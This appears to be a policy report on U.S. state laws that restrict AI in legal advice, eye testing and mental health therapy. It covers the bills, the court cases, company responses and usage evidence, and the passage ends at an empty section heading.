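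An earlier rewrite, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-B* (2025), had already replaced the ban on advice with a ban on impersonation, but it lacked the word "knowingly" and the defence. Each revision reduced the operator's legal risk. By the end, S7263 was no longer a sector deployment ban. A chatbot could have read the tenant's letter and drafted her reply as long as it did not pose as a lawyer, and she would no longer have been able to sue under the bill if the reply was wrong.

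Even this version failed. The matching bill in the other house, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-C* (2025), had 37 sponsors and reached its own third reading on 1 June. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the Senate sent its bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June without a floor vote. The legislature adjourned that day, at the end of a two-year cycle. NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) explains that bills that have not passed both houses by then die and have to start again under new numbers. Lack of time may have contributed, since a late budget pushed more than 500 bills into the final week and the sponsors had rewritten S7263 only ten days before the session ended. But the Senate had also sent the bill to the Rules Committee in June 2025, after it had waited over a month for a vote.

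Both houses of New York's legislature passed several other bills restricting AI, including a five-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots and a bill to protect newsroom staff against automation, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Gonzalez had more success with a bill on chatbots used by children, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to under-18s (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general will enforce it. Legislators seem to have found it easier to agree on protecting children than on protecting 14 fields of work, though one legislature's choices are weak evidence for a general rule.

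### Virginia and New Hampshire

Virginia's HB 669 began in January 2026 as a near copy of S7263, with the same ban on "substantive" responses and a right to sue. It covered schoolteachers as well as doctors, engineers and lawyers, according to VPAP's *HB669* (2026), a page from a nonpartisan tracker of Virginia politics. A month later a House committee replaced the text. The new version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 669* (2026), applied only to a "dedicated" AI system that posed as a licensed professional or gave individualised professional advice. It dropped the right to sue, gave companies 30 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could act, and capped each penalty at $7,500. It also exempted AI used for research and prototyping before release.

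The substitute never defined "dedicated". If the word means a product built for professional work, a specialist legal app would have been illegal, while a general-purpose chatbot could lawfully have given the same advice. That would have encouraged users to move to the largest AI companies and penalised the firms most likely to have hired lawyers to check their product. The committee approved the substitute by 20 votes to one, with one abstention. Two days later a subcommittee on spending shelved it without a dissenting vote, and it went no further.

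New Hampshire's SB 640 got further. The New Hampshire General Court's *Senate Bill 640-FN* (2026) would originally have barred anyone from using internet-based AI to offer a service that requires a professional licence, unless a licensed professional delivered it. The Senate narrowed the bill to mental health services, where other states have passed bans, and approved it by voice vote on 12 March. The narrower bill no longer covered legal advice. The original may not have covered it either, because it amended the rules of a licensing office that is separate from the courts, which admit New Hampshire's lawyers.

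A House committee voted 11 to 1 to recommend rejecting the bill, and the House did so on 14 May. In the New Hampshire General Court's *House Record* (2026), the committee said that broad definitions and "rigid consent requirements" might outlaw useful, low-risk tools already in use, and that the technology would soon make the text outdated. The first complaint was partly mistaken, because the Senate's version had dropped the requirement for clients' written consent, and the second would apply to nearly any statute about AI.

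As their bills advanced, sponsors in all three states gave up the breadth that would have made a ban effective. If a rule covers only impersonation or specialist products, people can still take the same question to a general chatbot. Extending the rule to every chatbot, however, threatens ordinary uses that legislators do not want to stop.

### Use by lawyers and the public, and the evidence of harm

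These bills mainly targeted advice to the public. Lawyers are already allowed to use AI in their own work, subject to their professional duties. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 30% of lawyers used AI tools in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, and the share has very likely risen since. Use by the public is harder to count, because a tenant who asks a general chatbot about an eviction leaves no record that a bar association or court can see. A state that banned such advice would therefore have trouble telling whether the ban had worked.

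There is much better evidence that AI makes legal mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such fabrications, and it had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested specialist legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they also gave false or unsupported answers, to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those versions are now two years old, and current ones may do much better.

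The lawyers in the Avianca case had licences, so their mistake supports checking AI's work more than restricting who may offer it. Licensing does help after a mistake, because a court or bar can discipline a lawyer and a client can sue for malpractice. Someone who relies on a chatbot alone may lose a case and have no clear claim against anyone. This lack of recourse is the strongest argument for restriction, and it was already a good one in Texas in 1999. It supports a right to compensation at least as well as it supports a ban, but New York's sponsors removed that right.

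Counts of fabricated citations don't measure how many clients lost money or a home because of them. Complaint data from Utah are a somewhat better measure of harm. Curl and colleagues report that the state let businesses apply for waivers from its rules on law-firm ownership and unauthorised practice, and that its regulator received only 20 complaints in total. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because clients don't complain about mistakes they don't notice.

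Lawyers and business groups nevertheless petitioned Utah's supreme court to limit the reforms, and did the same in Arizona, which had relaxed its own ownership rules. Utah's court raised the requirements for entry, while Arizona's refused to limit its reforms. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised providers fell from 39 to 11 in Utah and rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona. This suggests that entry rules can change the supply of legal services within three years, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of Utah's restrictions, because the two states' rules differed from the start and many of these providers have little to do with AI.

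### Why lifting a ban need not make law cheap

Curl and colleagues argue that licensing is only one of three bottlenecks between capable AI and cheaper legal results. The second is that much legal work is adversarial. A client in a lawsuit wants to win or settle well, and that depends on how good their lawyers are compared with the other side's. If AI halves the price of writing a motion, both sides may simply write twice as many, and winning would cost as much as before.

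Curl and colleagues' main historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side demands documents from the other. Computers made documents easier to search, but they also increased the number to search, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting or handing over too many. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average annual litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with legal fees above $250,000. These figures don't establish that digital documents caused the rise, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited. The figures are still some evidence against the idea that better tools automatically make litigation cheaper.

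Human attention is the third bottleneck. Judges have to decide cases, and clients have to understand what they sign. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel calculated that moving all $2.7 billion spent on civil legal aid into the $9.4 billion federal court system would add at most 30% to its capacity. If courts cannot keep up, people may be able to file cases more cheaply but wait longer for decisions. AI could help judges too, but Curl and colleagues think people should continue to decide cases, a view they call a value judgement.

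The argument is weaker for simple legal needs. A will has no opposing party, and Curl and colleagues exempt estate planning from the arms race. A debtor who would otherwise lose by default benefits greatly from filing any competent answer, even if the collector also has AI. Licensing is probably the main obstacle to services like these, the kind that Quicken Family Lawyer and Upsolve set out to provide. A state that lifted its restrictions could reasonably expect cheaper wills and fewer default judgments, but not necessarily cheaper lawsuits between large companies.

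AI may also lower some prices while the restrictions remain. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio, which sells practice-management software to law firms. Among 40,000 of Clio's customers, lawyers on average did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. Much of the remaining time went on finding clients, sending bills and other administration, none of which requires a licence. A lawyer who hands that work to software could serve more people at a lower price, but need not pass on the saving.

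## Automated eye tests in South Carolina

In 2016 South Carolina barred eye doctors from prescribing lenses based on an online eye test alone, and the company that offered the test left the state. The ban is still in force, and the state's supreme court upheld it in January 2026. South Carolina could stop the test by regulating doctors because nobody can use the result to buy glasses until an eye doctor turns it into a prescription. Texas had to ban Quicken Family Lawyer itself, because a will made with the program needed no lawyer's signature.

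### How an online eye test works

Glasses correct refractive errors, which are faults in how the eye focuses light. A short-sighted eye focuses light in front of the retina, and a long-sighted eye focuses it behind the retina. Eye doctors usually measure the error by having the patient read a chart through a series of trial lenses. They record it as the strength of the lens that corrects it, in dioptres.

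An online test has no trial lenses, so it has to estimate refractive error from what the user can see. *Validation of an Independent Web-Based Tool for Measuring Visual Acuity* (Wisse, Muijzer and colleagues, 2019) describes one such test, from the Dutch company Easee. The user stands no more than three metres from a computer screen and uses a phone to identify symbols and patterns of various sizes. The software treats any vision worse than 20/20 as a refractive error. It then distinguishes short sight from long sight with a red-and-green colour test and a questionnaire.

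The South Carolina case concerned a similar test from Opternative, a Chicago company that renamed itself Visibly in 2018. Justice John Few (2026) describes the service in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. Users must be between 18 and 55 and have had a lens prescription before. They fill in a medical history, stand ten feet from the screen and answer by voice or phone. The test is free, but it costs $35 to send the result to an eye doctor licensed in the user's state, who decides whether to write a prescription. The eye doctor may be an ophthalmologist, who is a medical doctor, or an optometrist, who is not a medical doctor but may also examine eyes and prescribe lenses.

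A licensed person therefore approved every prescription even before the ban. The ban went further than a rule requiring human approval, because it restricted the evidence that person could rely on.

The test measures how well the user sees and almost nothing else. The Richland County Court of Common Pleas' *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant-Intervenor* (2024) notes that the test takes no physical measurements of the eye and cannot detect disease. In a full examination, the doctor also measures the pressure inside the eye, inspects the front of the eye under a microscope, and widens the pupil to look at the retina and optic nerve.

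### Who wrote the ban

Most of what is known about the bill's origins comes from *Final Brief of Appellant*, by Windham, McNamara and Coleman, who represented the company but quote the optometrists' own documents. In 2015 the American Optometric Association, the national professional body, held a webinar for its state affiliates and offered them a model bill against online vision care. Michael Zolman, who led lobbying for the South Carolina Optometric Physicians Association, warned colleagues of "a huge threat to our profession" and urged them to "attack aggressively". The state association adapted the model bill and lobbied for it. The association avoided naming Opternative, because legislators dislike bills that single out one business, but one email after the bill passed read "take that Opternative!!!!!!"

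These documents are strong evidence that optometrists wanted to protect their income, much of which comes from selling frames to people who visit for an eye test. But they don't show that the health concerns were insincere. The state's medical association also backed the bill, according to the American Optometric Association. In *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams* (Holdman, 2026), however, Kurt Heitman said the state ophthalmologists' organisation did not share the optometrists' concern and that young, healthy patients did not need to come in every year.

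Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill on 16 May 2016, saying that it used "health practice mandates to stifle competition". Three days later the legislature overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate.

### Why the ban is easy to enforce

South Carolina's Eye Care Consumer Protection Law bars anyone from dispensing glasses or contact lenses without a valid prescription from a licensed provider. A prescription may not be based solely on refractive error or come from a "kiosk", which the law defines broadly enough to include a phone app. A doctor who breaks these rules commits professional misconduct and can face discipline from the licensing board.

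The state therefore doesn't need to monitor the software company or its customers. A resident can still take the test at home, but the result can't be used without a doctor's signature, and few doctors would risk their licence over a $35 review. Opternative said it withdrew because South Carolina's eye doctors would no longer use its test. Lens sellers provide a second check, since they also break the law if they accept an invalid prescription. A chatbot's advice has no such check, because a tenant, for example, can act on it as soon as she reads it.

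Some patients could still get around the ban, for instance by buying glasses from overseas websites that don't ask for a prescription. Doctors may also use the test alongside an in-person examination, but a patient who has to visit the office anyway has little reason to take it.

### Nine years in court

Opternative sued in October 2016, arguing that the law violated the state constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection. The law stayed in force throughout the case. A trial judge dismissed the suit in January 2018, ruling that the company lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. The reversal of that decision became final in August 2022. The trial court then upheld the law in 2024, and the state supreme court unanimously agreed on 21 January 2026.

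The company mainly argued that the state treated lenses differently from almost everything else a doctor can prescribe remotely. The Telemedicine Act, which South Carolina adopted a few weeks after the lens law, lets doctors prescribe online if they meet the same standard of care as in person. Eye doctors in the state already used an online service to prescribe eye drops based on patients' answers and photographs. Windham and colleagues argued that these patients could have the same hidden diseases as people who want new glasses, so it made no sense to trust a doctor's judgement in one case and not the other.

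They also argued that the law does not require an eye-health examination. It requires doctors to consider "medical findings" but does not specify which. A state official conceded under questioning that the law does not explicitly require testing and that an unlicensed assistant could collect the information. On this reading, a doctor may prescribe from answers that an assistant wrote on a clipboard but not from the same answers typed into an app. The optometrists' witnesses admitted that they had prescribed lenses without a full same-day examination, or would do so.

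The legal test was nevertheless very lenient toward the law. Both sides accepted that the law was valid if it was reasonably related to a legitimate public purpose, and the court required the company to disprove every conceivable justification for it. The expert statements also partly supported the company, as Few acknowledged, but he held that there was enough evidence of a benefit to public health. He reasoned that most eye doctors do full examinations before prescribing lenses, even if these are not always necessary, and that legislators could reasonably build on that practice.

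On eye drops, Few wrote that doctors who treat patients remotely usually see them in photographs or on video, whereas a doctor who relies on an automated chart never sees the eye. He added that legislators may address one risk without addressing every similar one. The distinction is real, but it is weakest for the diseases the experts stressed most. A phone photograph of a sore eye is a poor way to find glaucoma, for example, because it does not measure the pressure inside the eye.

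The ruling establishes that the law is constitutional, which requires much less evidence than showing that it improves health. Justice Few ended his opinion by saying he expected legislators to keep reviewing the policy as AI develops.

### The case for an in-person examination

The optometrists' best argument is that serious eye diseases often have no early symptoms. Melvin Shipp, an optometry professor who testified for them, said a full examination can reveal glaucoma, cataracts and macular degeneration, as well as signs of diabetes and high blood pressure. Retinal damage from diabetes is a leading cause of preventable blindness in the United States, and it usually progresses too slowly for the patient to notice. Many people see an eye doctor only because they need new glasses, and they may not go at all if they can renew a prescription at home.

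A badly fitting contact lens can scar the cornea and reduce vision without causing symptoms, and Shipp said that only an examination of the cornea can detect this. Mark Robinson, a neuro-ophthalmologist, added that a visit lets the doctor warn patients about wearing lenses too long or cleaning them badly. Both experts also worried that people would mistake the online test for a real eye examination. Opternative's website says that it is not one, but customers who receive a prescription could easily assume that it is.

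This is a convincing case for regular examinations, but a weaker one for requiring a visit at every renewal. Prescriptions in South Carolina expire after a year. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented Visibly, cites advice from the American Academy of Ophthalmology that healthy adults need a full examination every five to ten years before age 40, and every two to four years from 40 to 54. The firm also says Visibly refuses to serve customers four years in a row unless they prove they have had a full examination.

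A state could make such a condition law. Text published by the Washington State Legislature allows remote lens prescriptions for patients whose medical history makes them suitable, provided they are told that the test does not replace a full examination. A condition like this would detect less disease than requiring everyone to have an in-person examination each year, but it would inconvenience far fewer healthy people.

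Legislators choosing between these rules would need to know how many people skip an examination because they can renew online, and how often those examinations would have found something treatable. The supreme court's opinion gives neither figure and relies on experts' descriptions of what an examination can find.

### How accurate the tests are

The optometrists also doubted that the test measured refractive error properly. An optometrist quoted by the American Optometric Association found that Opternative's claim of accuracy was based on a trial of 30 people. The trial covered short sight up to 4 dioptres, while the company offered the test for short sight up to 5.5 dioptres and for long sight as well. In 2016 the television programme *Good Morning America* compared the test with a doctor's examination and got very different results, though both this comparison and the company's trial are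 weak evidence.

The Dutch test has better evidence behind it. Wisse and colleagues tried it on 100 healthy volunteers and compared the results with an optometrist's, treating a difference of up to half a dioptre as acceptable. With an improved version of the software, the average difference was 0.13 dioptres for eyes that were short-sighted or had no refractive error. For long-sighted eyes, of which there were only 17, it was 0.50, right at the limit.

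The test did less well in people's homes. Van der Zee, Jamal and colleagues (2025), in *Real world data on digital remote refraction in a healthy population*, compared its results with existing prescriptions for 6,386 eyes, choosing users who saw well and were happy with their glasses:

| | Short-sighted eyes | Long-sighted eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 dioptres of the existing prescription | 67% | 34% |
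| Within 0.75 dioptres | 82% | 50% |
| Type of error identified correctly | 96% | 44% |

Long-sighted young adults can often refocus without noticing, so the software can miss the error. These figures are for the software alone. In the commercial service, an optometrist checks the results and can correct or reject them. Conventional tests also vary, sometimes by as much as a dioptre between measurements. Both studies included researchers affiliated with Easee, and neither tested Opternative's product. They suggest that online testing is reasonable for mildly short-sighted adults if a professional reviews the result, and that the software alone is unreliable for long-sighted ones.

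### From federal objection to clearance

The American Optometric Association also complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to Comstock's *FDA to Opternative*, Opternative had registered its test as a low-risk device without getting it cleared. The FDA told the company in June 2016 that it had to submit the test for review. In its *Warning Letter* (2017), the agency asked the company to stop distributing the test immediately, but the company kept offering it until a recall in May 2019.

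The law firm Mintz's *Telemedicine Platform Recalled Over Failure to Obtain Pre-Market Clearance or Approval* (2019) explains that the FDA is usually relaxed about software that merely passes information to a doctor. Here the doctor apparently based the prescription on the test alone, so the agency treated the test as a diagnostic device. South Carolina had objected to much the same thing, but the FDA, unlike the state, would let the company return if it produced evidence of safety and effectiveness.

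Visibly returned with a more limited product, an app that the FDA cleared in August 2022 to help adults aged 22 to 40 check how well they see, with or without their glasses. According to Innolitics' *Visibly Digital Acuity Product* (2022), the app reports only whether each eye's vision is consistent with normal. It does not calculate a new prescription. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, which is neutral on such tests, says a doctor uses the result to renew a prescription only if the patient's vision has not changed. In a study of 329 people, the app agreed with a standard eye chart for 75.9%.

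The supreme court went too far in calling Visibly's test "FDA approved" and describing it as a way to determine refractive error. The FDA cleared the app as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which is a lower standard than approval, and the clearance does not cover measuring refractive error. South Carolina's law makes no exception for the cleared version, although that version avoids one of the original test's main weaknesses by not trying to work out a new prescription.

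### Other states, use and prices

There is no reliable current count of states with similar laws. Haley wrote in her veto message that South Carolina would be the eighth. The American Optometric Association later described it as one of a dozen at the time, and Wicklund, in *Ocular Telehealth Battle Heats Up With New Group, Lawsuit Appeal*, also counted at least a dozen. The totals probably differ because the laws vary. Indiana legalised telemedicine in 2016 but excluded lenses, as Becker's Hospital Review reports. Georgia requires a real-time examination but allows it to take place by telemedicine, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Visibly operates in 35 states, but the other 15 do not necessarily all ban it.

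Little is known about how many people use the test where it is legal. One ophthalmologist who worked with the company said he had tested thousands of people, so there was some demand, but it isn't clear what share of glasses wearers renew online. Krivacic (2016), an optometrist who tried the service, reported that the company charged $40 for a refraction, or $60 with a contact lens prescription. The 2026 opinion gives a fee of $35, though this may be for a narrower service. We can't tell from these figures whether glasses cost less in states that allow online renewal. The supreme court's opinion cites no study of the law's effect on prices, eye disease or the number of examinations, though the law was nearly ten years old.

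The ban has clearly kept Visibly out of South Carolina, but the recall makes it harder to say how long the law made the difference. The original test was off the market nationwide between 2019 and 2022, so South Carolina would not have had it in those years anyway. That leaves two periods when residents of other states could use the company's tests and South Carolinians could not: about three years before the recall and more than four since the clearance. This is good evidence of durable slowing, but it is based on where the service was available, not how many people used it, and the recall interrupts the five years that the definition requires.

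There is little sign that the state's ban moved development elsewhere. The company was already in Chicago and kept working on its software there, and it switched to a simpler product after the FDA objected. Other firms have expanded a different kind of remote eye care, in which a technician examines the patient in an office and a doctor then consults by video (Taylor 2024). Vision Monday's *Ocular Telemedicine Flourishes Amid a Patchwork of State Regulations* reports that the two leading providers operate in 34 and 42 states. Their service fits more easily within laws like South Carolina's because people still take the measurements, but it loses much of the labour saving that made the automated test attractive.

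## State bans on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. By November 2026 seven states had laws against AI therapists, some much narrower than Illinois's. A chatbot's advice about anxiety doesn't need anyone's signature, unlike a lens prescription in South Carolina. At least one specialised therapy app responded to the Illinois ban by blocking users there, but ChatGPT and other general-purpose models remained available.

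### What the Illinois act forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" extends the definition beyond treating illness, so it could cover an app that teaches students to cope with exam stress.

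Licensed therapists may still use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to write up notes, look for trends in anonymised client data and find other services for a client. Before using AI for any of this second group of tasks with a client whose sessions they record or transcribe, therapists must give the client a written explanation and get explicit consent. Agreeing to an app's general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the software produces.

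A therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which include offering empathy to someone in distress. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, so this part of the act is a human sign-off rule. The act also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews the results. Read literally, the act lets software propose a course of treatment but not warn the therapist that a client's messages sound suicidal. This seems the wrong way round, since a bad treatment plan can set a client back for months, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call.

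The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, probably because legislators meant to leave doctors' use of AI to the state's medical licensing law. But the act allows only a "licensed professional" to conduct psychotherapy, so read literally, it forbids psychiatrists, who are physicians, to offer psychotherapy at all. Nobody is likely to enforce it that way.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational material. A chatbot can hardly qualify for the first two, since the act defines them as the work of religious leaders and of people with their own experience of mental illness or addiction. It has a better chance with the self-help exemption, which covers material that is open to the public and does not "purport to offer" therapy. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends largely on how the company describes it. An app marketed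 as an AI therapist is illegal, but if the same app were marketed as a self-care companion, its maker would have a decent argument that it is legal. OpenAI has a similar argument for ChatGPT, which it doesn't market as therapy.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses therapists, enforces the act. It may investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected" violation without waiting for a complaint, but it will probably depend on complaints because it cannot see private conversations with a chatbot. People who like their chatbot have no reason to report it, so the department is most likely to hear about products that advertise openly or do visible harm.

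After a hearing, the department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If each customer counted separately, an app with 1,000 customers in Illinois could face fines of up to $10 million, which is a strong reason for a small company to leave the state.

The act's purpose clause mentions only protecting people who seek therapy. The state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), adds that the law will protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Illinois stated this economic aim openly, whereas the optometrists' economic motives in South Carolina came to light mainly through documents in a lawsuit.

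### How the seven states' laws differ

State legislators took up the idea quickly, but most of their bills failed. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 46 bills on AI in clinical care across 27 states in 2026. Seven of them, in six states, had become law by mid-year. The laws on therapy mostly rely on the states' existing power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

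| State | In force | What it forbids | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist, or offering AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care | Fines of up to $15,000; also covers school counselling |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Fines of up to $10,000 |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Much the same as Illinois | Exempts approved research |
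| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Much the same as Illinois | Copies much of the Illinois text |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Allows private lawsuits |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Much the same as Illinois | Treats a violation as an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and most uses of AI in treatment | Lets AI talk to a client if the therapist takes part live |

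These are the seven states on Ruder's list. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts only six, leaving out Colorado and Maine but adding Utah, which regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them. Sources also disagree about when Rhode Island's ban starts. Becker's Behavioral Health says January 2027, while Moen and Manatt Health say it took effect in June 2026. Becker's probably confused the ban with the state's separate law on companion chatbots, which starts in January 2027.

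Tennessee's law is much weaker than the others and is not really a sector deployment ban. A company can offer a chatbot that treats depression as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional. The state can fine violators $5,000, and customers can sue under the state's consumer protection act.

Whether Nevada's law bans a system depends on what its makers designed it to do. If psychologists build an app to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that teaches people to challenge unhelpful thoughts, the app is illegal. A general-purpose model that teaches the same techniques on request is probably legal, because nobody programmed it specifically for mental health care. Virginia's failed bill on professional advice had the same weakness, since it would have covered only "dedicated" systems.

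Vermont's ban leaves more room for development because it exempts studies that a research ethics board has approved and lets mental health professionals prescribe or recommend software that counts as a medical device. The Illinois act has no research exemption, although a university could argue that volunteers in a trial are not "the public". A company that wants to test a therapy chatbot on patients has a clearer legal position in Vermont, but there is no sign yet that any company has moved a trial for this reason.

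Colorado forbids AI to communicate therapeutically with a client unless the client, the therapist and the software are all interacting in real time (quoted in DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation*, 2026). The rule would allow a therapist to try a chatbot exercise with a client during a session, but not to assign it for the following week. Manatt Health reports that Colorado has also forbidden public and private insurers to pay for psychotherapy by an AI system. The payment ban is easier to enforce than a ban on conversations because insurers keep records, but it doesn't cover apps that people use for free or pay for themselves.

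Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Under a May 2025 law, a chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Its operator may not sell users' health information or target ads based on what users type. An operator that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence. In March 2026, Utah's AI office agreed to relax certain rules for a company that offers AI psychiatry.

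The seven states have about 32 million residents, a little under a tenth of the American population. An app maker can block users in those states and still sell to the rest of the country, so it has little reason to move its engineers or abandon the product. Adding California would have more than doubled the number of people covered.

### California's veto

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. It would have barred companies from offering therapy by AI and limited therapists to using AI for administrative and supporting tasks, much as in Illinois. Its co-sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists, of marriage and family therapists and of behavioural health providers, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers, according to *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

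Supporters of the bill worried that chatbots would mishandle a crisis. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed it, warned of a "clinician bottleneck" if a licensed person had to check AI's work (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, Senator Steve Padilla's office said that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that more people were turning to chatbots. Both sides could cite these facts. Growing use makes protection from bad chatbots more urgent, but the shortage of providers means that many people who lose access to a chatbot won't find a therapist.

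Several organisations wanted to change the bill more than defeat it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, took the position "support if amended" (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). The hospital association and ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

California's Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate passed it by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, and the legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

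Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he objected partly to requiring professionals to approve routine screening decisions directly. Under the bill, AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. That is a sensible precaution when someone reports suicidal thoughts, but it takes up a scarce professional's time for little benefit when the answers show no problem. Newsom invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

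He signed AB 1979 instead. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and forbids AI to perform by itself any function that legally requires a licensed person. It also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. The duty to preserve judgement falls on health facilities, so AB 1979 will probably affect clinics more than companies that sell wellness apps to the public.

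On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding software. He said it would have made the state's labour commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. The veto leaves a weakness in AB 1979's human sign-off rule, because nurses or therapists who fear retaliation may hesitate to overrule a system that their employer has bought and wants them to use.

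Californians still have some protection, because state law already forbids AI to imply that it is a licensed professional, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Ruder counts Tennessee, whose law does much the same, so by that standard California might almost count as an eighth state.

### What companies did after the bans

Slingshot AI trained its therapy app, Ash, for conversations about mental health. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash got a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message said that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to do harm.

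Another company, Earkick, stayed in Illinois. It removed medical language from its marketing and began calling its product a chatbot for self-care, although the product worked much as before. This may be enough to qualify for the Illinois act's self-help exemption. If so, the ban mainly removes companies that are unwilling to relabel their products, and makes it harder for users to tell what the relabeled products are for.

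It isn't clear whether IDFPR has fined anyone or how many complaints it has received. Ash's withdrawal shows that the act can influence a company without a fine. Bednarz and colleagues made the same argument about rules on legal practice.

General-purpose chatbots have changed both in Illinois and elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged 91% of the updated model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed both the test and the standard, so the figures are better evidence of improvement than of safety. The company made the change for users everywhere after parents had sued it over a teenager's death, so the Illinois act was probably a minor influence at most.

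Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, may do more to change these products. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws commonly require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI and to respond to signs of a crisis, for example by giving the number of a suicide hotline. In September, California added another law that requires independent child-safety audits and lets harmed children sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

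These laws also have gaps. Many apply only to chatbots that behave in humanlike ways. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to write the rules to exempt some of their main products. If they succeed in states that also ban AI therapy, small specialised apps will face stricter rules there than the most widely used chatbots.

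### How many people use chatbots for mental health

DHInsights reports that about 16% of people, and more than a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, have used a consumer AI tool to look for information about their mental health. These figures include people who looked up a symptom once, so they overstate how many use a chatbot as a therapist.

Young people's use of AI for mental health advice is growing fast. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 early that year, and 13% said they had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. A later survey of the same age group, led by Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, found that use had risen by 60% in a year to about one in five. Most users had not told a parent or doctor, so reports from parents and doctors would miss much of the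 use and probably much of the harm.

People who already have a mental health condition seem to use chatbots much more. In *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), Rousmaniere and colleagues surveyed 499 American adults who reported such a condition and had used a chatbot in the past year. Nearly half had used one for mental health support, and almost all of them used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited people online and left out anyone who had not used AI, so the result does not apply to everyone with depression or anxiety. It suggests that most people who turned to chatbots for mental health support were using general-purpose ones before any state banned a specialised one.

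OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week worldwide. The estimate depends on software that classifies conversations, and such rare events are hard to count accurately. But even half that number would far exceed the likely number of users of any therapy app.

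### Deaths and mishandled crises

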